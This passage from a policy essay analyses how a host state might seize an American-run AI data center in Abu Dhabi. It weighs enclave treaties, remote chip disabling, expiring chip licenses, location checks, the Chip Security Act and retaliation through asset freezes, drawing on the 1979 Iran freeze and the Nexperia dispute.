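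An enclave cannot physically stop soldiers, but it gives a government more reason not to send them. Russia could call its takeovers temporary management, and Mali could cite unpaid taxes. A treaty that bans all entry without permission leaves a government much less room for such explanations. The government would also be in a dispute with the United States, not just with a company. That might deter a government that wants good relations with Washington, but it did not deter Khomeini from endorsing the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran.

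An enclave also would not stop officials from threatening employees at home, as Russian agents did in Moscow, though giving staff immunity would make such threats illegal.

A power cut might not break the treaty unless the treaty promised electricity. Even then, the host could blame the outage on a damaged transformer. The campus could have its own generators, as Guantánamo does. But at 40 percent efficiency, diesel generators would need about 1.1 million barrels of fuel to supply 1 gigawatt for 30 days, more than half of a large supertanker's load. The tanker would also have to get through the host's waters, and in a war like the one in 2026 it might not reach the Gulf.

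## Remote disabling and expiring licenses for exported chips

A treaty cannot physically prevent a host state from seizing a data center, but a lock built into the chips might leave the state with little it could use. The supplier or its government could disable the chips from abroad or let them shut down when their licenses expire. No AI chip on the market is known to have such a lock, but companies have cut off other products and services in foreign countries, sometimes within days.

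### Cut-offs from 2022 to 2026

Russian troops who occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in 2022 took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer. CNN reported that some of it ended up in Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometers away. The combine harvesters there would not start because someone, probably the dealer, had locked them remotely. The machines were still worth something as parts, and CNN's source said people were already looking for experts to bypass the lock.

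A host state can block remote commands to disable AI chips by cutting the data center's network cable, since the chips connect through that network. A modern combine harvester, by contrast, has its own cellular connection, which a thief may not think to block.

In 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, without any lock on the refiner's machines. The European Union sanctioned Nayara, which is 49 percent owned by Russia's Rosneft, on July 18. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts. Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data. It sued in the Delhi High Court and got its service back about a week after the cut-off. The refinery kept running, presumably because its control systems did not need Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, an American company, acted because of the European sanctions, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned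 Nayara.

In June 2026 a US license requirement interrupted an AI service itself. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The reported reason was that the models' safeguards could be bypassed, exposing their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone, which stopped some businesses' work mid-task. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. Foreign customers regained access to Fable on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

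The order did not cover Anthropic's other models or affect anyone's chips. It worked because Anthropic was running the covered models. If a host state had seized the chips and copied the weights, a letter to Anthropic would not have stopped that state from using the models.

### Checking where a chip is

The simplest of the proposed chip mechanisms only finds out where a chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay *t* limits the chip's distance *d* from the server:

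d ≤ c × t / 2

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Abu Dhabi within 5 milliseconds, round trip, it is at most 750 kilometers away. It cannot be in China, whose border is more than 2,000 kilometers from the city.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that software-based location verification would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

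Nvidia already sells chips that customers can monitor this way. Its Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses data from servers and communication delays to judge whether the chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no start date. The requirement might apply to Core42, which rents out chips in Abu Dhabi.

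A location check would not detect most seizures, because the chips would stay where they were. The new managers could let every chip keep responding from Abu Dhabi. The check would be more useful if the host started shipping chips to China. If the host disconnected the chips before shipping them, the supplier would see that they had stopped responding, but the chips would still work.

### Sending a stop command

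The supplier sends a digitally signed stop command, each chip checks the signature, and the chip's firmware then prevents it from running. The supplier could stop a whole campus within minutes of learning about a seizure.

But a stop command has to reach the chips, and a government could block it by cutting the campus's outside connections before its police entered. The command is therefore more likely to work against a thief who doesn't know about it than against a state that has planned a seizure. It also requires an official or executive to decide, perhaps at night and with poor information, to shut down billions of dollars of equipment in a friendly country.

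### Licenses that run out

An expiring license doesn't have this problem, because the chip stops unless somebody acts to keep it running. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) calls the idea "offline licensing". Designs differ, but it would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a public key into the chip. The chip can use it to check the supplier's signature but not to forge one.
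2. The chip generates a random number, and the operator sends it to the supplier.
3. The supplier signs a license containing that number and an allowance of computing work.
4. The chip checks the signature and the number, so nobody can reuse an old license or one issued for another chip.
5. The chip subtracts from the allowance as it works. When nothing is left, it slows down or stops until it gets a new license.

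The chip doesn't need a direct connection to the supplier to receive a license. If each license took up a kilobyte, licenses for 350,000 chips would fit on a cheap memory stick.

Ansari describes a version from the research organization RAND in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its normal speed. A gigawatt campus with the computing power of 1.2 million H100s would then have that of 12,000. This is still a lot of computing power, but it would probably be of little use for large models because it would be spread over so many slow chips.

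Another design would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, so that defeating one would not disable the others. Each block needs up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

| | In products | Prototypes | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Checks on individual H100 chips | Checks in tamper-resistant hardware |
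| Stop command | Phones and farm machines | None known for AI chips | Off-switches on AI chips |
| Expiring license | Intel's paid licenses for extra processor features | None known for AI chips | Licenses that slow or stop AI chips |

Experts disagree about how soon AI chips could have expiring licenses. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that firmware updates could add them without a physical redesign, since chips such as the H100 already have suitable security features. Ansari is less optimistic, citing an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. CNAS warns that commercial security features are usually not designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

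They may assume different attackers. A firmware lock might be good enough against a smuggler with a few hundred chips, but a government holding a whole campus would have more engineers and more time. A state with physical possession may be able to defeat any of these locks, but the work might take too long to be worth doing. If each chip took an hour of skilled labor, 100 engineers would need about 20 months to unlock 350,000 chips, which would lose much of their value in that time.

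### Thirty days or a year

A state that seized the chips could use them fully for at most 30 days under a 30-day license, or up to a year under a one-year license. But the longer license is less likely to shut down an innocent customer by accident.

The supplier also has to choose how often to renew licenses. If a license lasts L days and the supplier replaces it every R days, a state that seizes the chips can use them for between L − R and L more days. An interruption in renewals could stop the chips only if it lasted at least L − R days. The last column below uses the rent of $24 billion a year for a gigawatt campus.

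| License | Renewal | Use left after a seizure | Shortest interruption that could stop the chips | Most the use could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Daily | 6 to 7 days | 6 days | $0.5 billion |
| 30 days | Weekly | 23 to 30 days | 23 days | $2 billion |
| 90 days | Every 30 days | 60 to 90 days | 60 days | $5.9 billion |
| 1 year | Every 30 days | 335 to 365 days | 335 days | $24 billion |

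If Washington had blocked chip licenses instead of models during the 19-day cut-off in 2026, campuses with 7-day licenses would have stopped, while those with 30-day licenses would have kept running. A physical network failure is less of a threat because someone could bring in new licenses on a drive.

Thirty days would be too short for the eight-month training run described earlier, which used a twentieth of a campus. But it could be long enough to help an army through the worst part of a war, and copying a model's weights takes minutes. The state could also time a seizure for just after a renewal.

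Expiring licenses only loosely limit how many days a seized chip can run. It is hard to give a chip a reliable clock when a hostile party controls the building, so CNAS describes a license that counts operations instead of days. A state could then run the chips at half speed and make a 30-day allowance last 60 days.

None of this would help against coerced access, because an operator under pressure would keep requesting licenses and the supplier would keep issuing them.

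### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main American bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, is about finding smuggled chips and does not require a way to disable them. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

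The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. This could be a location tracker, but on-site audits or legal attestations might also count, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). An August 2025 version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) was stricter on this point, requiring a mechanism that permits location verification. CBO expects the department to need only about 10 more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

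Under the committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the basic requirement would take effect within a year of enactment. Exporters would also have to report when a mechanism could no longer confirm that a chip was in a permitted place, including because of tampering. The department could later require stronger mechanisms, but in the worst case this would take about four years. Rehman also objects that the audits are only "periodic", so a company that knew when inspectors were coming could move chips beforehand.

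An early draft of the bill did not mandate kill switches and barred features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The draft left throttling (deliberately slowing a chip) to a feasibility study. If Congress passes a bill like this in December 2026, the United States would still need a later rule or law to require locks.

In June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding a version of the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders agreed to include the act and two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on December 3. Congress had not yet passed the package, and its final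 text was due within days.

The act would probably do nothing about a seizure in Abu Dhabi. The committee's text is about chips illegally diverted to "destinations of concern". If a UAE ministry seized chips in the UAE, they would still be in the country, and the July 2026 export rule already treats UAE government agencies as approved users.

### Nvidia, its industry association and Foster

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own staff had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia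 never put this in writing and did not comment. In late November, it decided to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds, which suggests that Foster was right about location checks, at least in software.

Trade associations also said that suppliers should validate the technology worldwide before any law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, replied that this was circular, because nobody could test a system worldwide while the industry opposed deploying it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds location checks affordable and useful for producing leads on smugglers, but says their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends combining them with physical inspections.

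Nvidia's position on disabling is much firmer. In August 2025 it said that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them.

Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, wants to go further than tracking. Before the Chip Security Act was introduced, he told Reuters that chips without a proper export license should be unable to start up. In November 2026 he said a bill planned for the new year would require licenses to operate advanced AI chips. Of these proposals, this one is closest to the locks described above, but it is not yet a bill.

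### Hackers and false alarms

Hackers who stole the key that signs a supplier's stop commands could shut down every chip that accepts them, including those in American hospitals and military bases. Expiring licenses are safer in this respect. A thief with the signing key could issue extra licenses, which would defeat the supplier's control but leave the chips running. An attack on the supplier's license servers would stop the chips only if the supplier failed to fix the problem before the licenses ran out.

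Building keys and signature methods permanently into hardware creates a longer-term problem. If researchers found a way to break the signature method, nobody could replace it with a software update, and the supplier would have to replace the chips or accept that the lock no longer works. On the other hand, CNAS points out that regular renewals can force users to install security updates.

Mistaken shutdowns may be the stronger objection to remote disabling, because recent cut-offs harmed ordinary customers more than they harmed any enemy. Anthropic's American users lost access to Mythos and Fable because the company could not distinguish them from foreign users. A billing error, a faulty update or a badly written U.S. government order could similarly lead a chip supplier to cut off legitimate customers.

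Longer licenses would allow more time to correct a mistake. Slowing the chips in steps, for example to 80 percent and then 50 percent of full speed, would also warn the operator. Hospitals and emergency services could have separate, longer licenses. Each of these protections would also help a state that seized the data center, since officials could run their own work on the machines with the most generous licenses.

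### Sovereignty and Chinese chips

Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disabling is political, because many states will not accept another government's power to switch off their computers. Several governments could share the power. If three governments each had a vote and two had to agree to withhold licenses, the UAE could have one of the votes without being able to protect a seizure alone. Researchers have suggested arrangements of this kind, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed one in detail. CSET proposes that an independent, certified organization run the servers for location checks. A similar organization could issue licenses under a contract listing the only grounds for refusal.

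A buyer who dislikes such terms could buy Chinese chips instead. For now, these would be a poor substitute, because Huawei produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia. But a lock takes years to develop, and Chinese companies will be making more chips by the time it is ready.

Even a suspected lock can hurt sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and Chinese officials soon discouraged companies from buying it. This was partly why Nvidia so firmly denied that its chips have kill switches. Putting locks on chips bound for the Gulf would make such denials harder to believe elsewhere.

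The United States could let buyers import more chips without a license if they accept security features. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposed letting companies in less trusted countries import up to 200 H100-equivalents a year without a license, or 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. The Trump administration has since withdrawn the rule that Burga wanted to amend, but the same bargain could be used elsewhere. The United States has already given away much of what it could have offered in the UAE, because the July 2026 rule lets approved users import chips without a license and does not require a lock.

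### When a disabling threat deters

A lock can deter a seizure only if the host knows about it, expects it to work and expects the supplier to use it. A secret lock would destroy trust in the supplier if anyone found it.

A lock could greatly reduce what a state gains from seizing a data center. Without one, a state that eventually paid $15 billion for a $30 billion campus would recover that cost in about eight months of use, as calculated earlier. With a 30-day license that the state could not defeat, it would get at most $2 billion worth of computing time. If it thought it had a 50% chance of defeating the lock immediately, it could expect about $13 billion worth in the first year (2 + 0.5 × 22) and would break even early in the second.

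Locking the chips would not deter a state that only wanted to keep American companies from using the campus, since the lock would help it do that. It would also do little against a state that wanted model weights or stored data.

The host must also expect the chips to keep running as long as it leaves the operator alone. Otherwise it has less to lose from a seizure. Russia was in this position when it kept planes that were already under sanctions. The 2026 cut-off damaged this kind of trust, because the Commerce Department published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

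Satellite navigation is an older example. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny them in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial alone made even allies pay for a replacement. They think AI companies will have more trouble reassuring foreign governments, because the companies also answer to shareholders and creditors.

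A threat to disable chips is most likely to deter if both governments agree in advance to reserve it for narrow circumstances, such as the forced removal of the operator. Adding the threat after the buyer has paid, or using it in an unrelated dispute, is most likely to cause distrust. Shortening licenses during a crisis would be especially risky, because a host that saw its 90-day licenses become 7-day ones might seize the chips before the old licenses ran out.

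The next chance to negotiate such terms in Abu Dhabi may come in April 2027, when the license exemption for G42 and Core42 is due to expire. Washington could offer to renew it on the condition that new chips have expiring licenses once these exist. The condition would not cover chips already installed or the UAE government agencies, whose exemption has no such deadline.

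## Retaliation as a deterrent in the Iran asset freeze and the Nexperia dispute

Besides disabling or withholding chips, a home state can punish a seizure by freezing the host's money, blocking its trade or refusing to help with its defense. These threats prevent a seizure only if the host believes them and cares about what it would lose.

### Hostages in a business deal

In his 1983 article *Credible Commitments*, the economist Oliver Williamson explained how two parties can rely on each other when no court can fully enforce their deal. Each gives the other a "hostage", something it would lose by breaking the agreement. For example, a buyer who wants a supplier to build a special factory might pay for part of it, so that the buyer would also lose money by walking away.

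A good hostage is worth a lot to the side that gives it and little to the side that holds it, because the holder may otherwise be tempted to keep it. An AI campus is therefore a poor hostage, since the host state could use the machines.

For a host that weighs only gains and losses, seizure pays if

G > p × L

where G is the gain from the seizure, p is the probability that the home state retaliates and L is what the retaliation would cost the host. Suppose the host values a $30 billion campus at its full price and expects to pay no compensation.

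| Loss from retaliation | How likely retaliation must be to deter |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | Even certain retaliation is not enough |
| $40 billion | More than 75% |
| $100 billion | More than 30% |
| $300 billion | More than 10% |

The loss from a freeze is usually much smaller than the amount frozen, because the owner may get the money back. If the United States froze $100 billion of a host state's assets for three years without paying interest, and the host could have earned 8 percent a year, the cost to the host would be about $21 billion (100 × (1 − 1/1.08³)). This is less than the value of a $30 billion campus, so the freeze would not deter the host from seizing one.

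The chips may also be worth much more to the host than their market price. If a government expected them to decide a war, it might value them at $90 billion, and a $100 billion penalty would then deter seizure only if the penalty were more than 90 percent likely.

Secret demands are even harder to deter. If an intelligence service values access at $200 million and sees a 0.1 percent chance of a $100 billion penalty, the expected penalty is only $100 million, half of what the access is worth to it.

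### The freeze of Iranian assets

President Carter froze the Iranian government's assets ten days after students seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. Carswell's *Economic Sanctions and the Iran Experience* puts the total at more than $12 billion in deposits, gold and other property. Carswell was deputy Treasury secretary at the time, so he had some reason to present the policy as a success.

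The freeze came too late to deter the seizure, and Washington could not have said exactly how much Iran stood to lose. Treasury officials first estimated the assets at a little over $8 billion and took eight months to establish that the total was above $11 billion.

More than $5.6 billion of Iran's money was in overseas branches of American banks, mostly in Britain, and Iran sued in London to get it back. The United States argued that it could block dollar accounts abroad because nearly all dollar payments went through New York. No court decided the question, and some experts thought Iran would eventually have won. But European governments did not want to help Iran while it was holding diplomats. They might be less patient with the United States if it froze a Gulf state's deposits over a data center.

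Iran held the hostages for 14 months. During that time it went to war with Iraq and its oil income fell to almost nothing, so it needed the frozen money much more by the end. Carswell admits that nobody knows exactly why Iran settled. The hostages had also become an embarrassment, and President-elect Reagan had said that negotiations would stop when he took office. But by January 1981 Iran had dropped its demands for an apology and $24 billion in guarantees, and the remaining negotiations were mostly about money.

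### The Algiers Accords and the claims tribunal

Algeria mediated the final agreements, which the United States and Iran initialed on January 19, 1981, according to the Justice Department. The Bank of England held the money in escrow, so neither side had to go first and trust the other to follow. According to a 1986 opinion from the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, the United States transferred more than $7.955 billion in cash, gold and securities.

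The overseas deposits and the $2.4 billion held by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York came to about $8 billion, which was close to everything Carter could return quickly. Banks and companies in the United States held most of the rest, and American creditors had tied it up in about 20 courts. Such claims can make it hard for a government to return frozen assets, which weakens its promise to release them if the host gives back what it took.

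Iran also had to repay $3.6 billion to American and European banks immediately (Al-Khudari 2026, *From the hostage crisis to today's war*). Another $1 billion went into a fund to pay American claimants, and Iran promised to refill it as necessary (Carter's report on the deal, Reagan Library). The shareholders of Yukos had no such fund and have spent years looking for Russian property to seize.

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague has completed more than 3,900 cases (Schwebel and Teitelbaum, 2017, *The Latest Award from the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal*). In February 2026 it was still considering several multibillion-dollar Iranian claims, most of them about military equipment that the shah had bought (Smyth, 2026, *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip*). In 2016 the United States paid Iran $400 million in cash to settle part of one claim. Iran released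 five Americans from prison at almost the same time, and critics called the payment a ransom.

The freeze helped Americans recover money and probably helped bring the hostages home. But Carswell worried that Saudi and other foreign investors would see themselves as future targets. If they moved their money elsewhere, a later American threat to freeze it would be weaker.

### Russia's frozen reserves

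Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The freeze did not end the war, and it left Russia with less to lose when it decided a few weeks later whether to keep the leased airliners.

The West could still threaten to confiscate the frozen Russian assets permanently. In December 2025, EU leaders instead chose to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine, partly because Belgium, where most of the assets were held, feared lawsuits and Russian retaliation. Carter's allies also much preferred a freeze to confiscation in 1980. After a freeze, the home state can still offer to release the assets in return for the seized property.

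### How the Netherlands intervened in Nexperia

The Chinese company Wingtech owned Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and electronics, so the Netherlands was the host state and China was the home state.

Washington had put Wingtech on a trade blacklist, and in June 2025 American officials told the Dutch that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to avoid the restrictions, according to court papers described in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025). The chief executive also controlled Wingtech. He had ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million of silicon wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, from another of his companies, although Nexperia needed only about a third of them.

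On September 30 the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to keep vital goods available in an emergency. *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025) says the ministry could then block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The ministry did not take Wingtech's shares or run the factories. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the minister acted because the chief executive was improperly moving money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity. The minister denied that other countries had pressed him to act.

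Some of Nexperia's managers brought a separate case, and in early October an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and transferred all but one of the company's shares to a trustee.

China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. About 70 percent of the company's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, which assembles and tests chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Honda had to stop making some cars, and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*.

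Beijing lifted the ban after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in late October. On November 19, the Dutch government suspended its order as a gesture of goodwill, seven weeks after issuing it.

Chinese retaliation probably contributed to that decision, but the Dutch government was also giving up less than it seemed, because the court had already removed the chief executive and its measures stayed in force. Although retaliation could influence a minister worried about car factories, it did not return control of Nexperia to Wingtech.

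### A company split in two

Nexperia's Chinese unit then ignored instructions from headquarters, and headquarters stopped sending it wafers. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation of the company and kept the chief executive suspended. The court said the split had severely disrupted production, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*.

Both halves of Nexperia have since looked for substitutes. The Chinese unit's top executive told Chinese state media that it began mass production with larger wafers less than 11 months after the cutoff, according to Zhang (2026), *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*. Headquarters is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. It also got a $60 million loan from a Dutch public lender, according to Techzine's *Nexperia denies that it intends to harm Wingtech shareholders*.

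In July 2026 the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed to help the companies settle the dispute themselves (Wang, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*, 2026). The dispute instead got worse in August, when a court in Dongguan froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets. Wingtech had sued Nexperia there for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of control (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). Nexperia (2026) said the freeze did not affect its daily operations. It has sued Wingtech in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026).

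On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its search for investors. Fines for violating the order could reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. It also says the court-appointed officials proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and a minority stake in everything else. The officials say they are not currently trying to divide the company.

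By then Wingtech had been without control of Nexperia for more than a year. Wingtech lost 623 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, after making a profit of 1.5 billion yuan in the same period of 2025.

The Netherlands is a stable democracy with independent courts, so its intervention in Nexperia suggests that democracies, not just autocracies, might interfere with American companies' data centers. If a European government feared that Washington was about to order an American cloud company to cut off the country's hospitals, it could forbid the company to remove chips, delete software or move work abroad. It could impose the ban before having to justify it in court.

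The Netherlands controlled Nexperia's headquarters but not the plant where most of its products were finished. A state that seized an AI campus would have a similar problem if the login systems, models and engineers were in America. Nexperia's Chinese unit could find other wafers within a year, but a state that seized a campus would struggle to find another supplier of frontier chips.

### What the UAE and the United States hold over each other

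The United States and the UAE both have a lot to lose from a dispute, but many of their threats would also hurt whoever carried them out.

| Who could use it | Source of leverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Emirati investments in America | A freeze could frighten other investors |
| United States | Future chips, parts and software | Less useful if the host needs only the chips it has |
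| United States | Interceptors, spare parts and troops | American forces also need Emirati bases |
| UAE | Stargate UAE | Much of it is probably Emirati property |
| UAE | Al Dhafra Air Base | Closing it could leave the UAE less protected |
| UAE | New investment in America | The UAE would give up the returns |
| UAE | Oil and gas exports | The UAE would lose income |

The Emirati investments in America are probably the strongest of these deterrents to a seizure. Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds have hundreds of billions of dollars invested abroad, much of it in the United States, and the UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years. In the 2025 agreement, it also committed to fund data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Once built, the American data centers would be within reach of American courts and police, which would make them a hostage in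 almost exactly Williamson's sense.

The UAE's spending on the Abu Dhabi campus gives it another reason for restraint. The Emirati company G42 is reportedly paying for the campus, while American companies are to operate the AI systems (Chavez 2025, *U.S. AI Statecraft*). If the American companies left, G42 would have an expensive site that might not work properly.

Microsoft's separate agreement with G42 has more formal protection, including security rules, financial penalties and arbitration in London. Stargate UAE had no comparable agreement when Chavez wrote in October 2025. At that time American officials expected chip licenses to include inspection rights and a ban on Chinese personnel, which would have given Washington a way to respond gradually to violations.

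Washington gave up much of that leverage with the July 2026 export rule. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on the UAE's relations with China or Russia. Washington could restrict chip exports again, but it would have to withdraw a benefit it had already granted instead of withholding the next license.

### Deterrence in a war or under a new ruler

War could make American threats stronger or weaker. If missiles were falling on Abu Dhabi, losing American interceptors would hurt the UAE far more than losing investments in New York. But the United States would also need Al Dhafra air base and might ignore the requisition of some chips to keep it. If the United States had already run short of interceptors, the UAE would lose little by angering it.

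The host would also gain more from seizing the computing power during a war. If its gain doubled from $30 billion to $60 billion and its expected loss from retaliation stayed at $40 billion, a threat that had deterred it in peacetime would fail.

A new ruler might not care about the same losses as the old one. Freezing Sheikh Tahnoun's companies might even please a rival who had just removed him from power. State investments and access to dollars would be better targets because any government would need them. But Khomeini supported the embassy seizure even though Iran had billions of dollars in American banks and depended on American spare parts.

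A new ruler may also not know what the old one agreed to. American officials could tell several senior members of the ruling family, not just the president, how the United States would respond to a seizure. A public agreement would reach more people but would make it harder for either government to compromise.

### When the home state does not want to retaliate

Freezing Emirati assets would hurt American banks, fund managers and companies with Emirati shareholders. Other American companies in the Gulf would worry about losing their own sites. All of them might urge the president to negotiate, and the company that had lost its data center might join them if it hoped to get the machines back.

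Whether the current administration would retaliate is especially hard to predict. Trump has threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad, so he might not want to take risks for one that lost a site. Just Security also reports that the UAE's national security adviser paid half a billion dollars for a share of a crypto business started by the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The president's family therefore has a financial interest in good relations with the adviser, who also controls G42. It is unclear whether this would affect the administration's decision.

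Congress has tried to make retaliation automatic before. The Hickenlooper Amendment of 1962 required the president to cut off aid to countries that took American property without taking steps to compensate the owners. The United States applied it to Ceylon in 1963. Peru took an American-owned oil company in 1968, but President Nixon avoided applying the amendment because he wanted to keep negotiating. A similar law for data centers would make a freeze more likely, but presidents would look for ways around it whenever they had other business with the host.

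A threat to impose smaller penalties in stages would be more believable. Washington could stop new chip shipments on the first day, freeze the assets of the officials and companies involved a week later, and freeze state investments only if the host kept the campus. Disabling the chips remotely, if they supported it, could be one of the steps. The host would have a reason to stop at each stage because it would still have something to lose.

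### The campus as the host's own hostage

The UAE could also use the campus to deter American retaliation in disputes unrelated to AI. Suppose Washington planned to freeze the assets of an Emirati bank for helping Iran evade sanctions. An Emirati official could say that the grid might not be able to supply the campus that summer. OpenAI would then have a reason to lobby against the freeze, much as carmakers had a reason to want a quick end to the Nexperia dispute.

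A threat to cut the power would be more believable than a threat to seize the campus, because officials could cut it for a few days and then restore it. The threat would also become stronger as American customers moved more work to the campus.

Without new chip deliveries, the campus would give the UAE less leverage every year. If the chips were written off over five years, a $30 billion campus that included $20 billion of chips would have a book value of $18 billion after three years. Emirati investments in America would probably lose value more slowly. New chips would restore the UAE's leverage, but it can get them only while its relations with Washington are good.

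If both sides carried out their threats, Washington might hold Emirati money while Abu Dhabi held the campus. They could then arrange a swap like the one in 1981, with a third country holding the money until American staff regained control of the site. They would need to do this quickly, because although Iran's gold and dollars were still valuable after 14 months, a campus seized for that long would have lost about two-thirds of its share of the world's computing power, and any stolen model weights could have been copied to unknown places.
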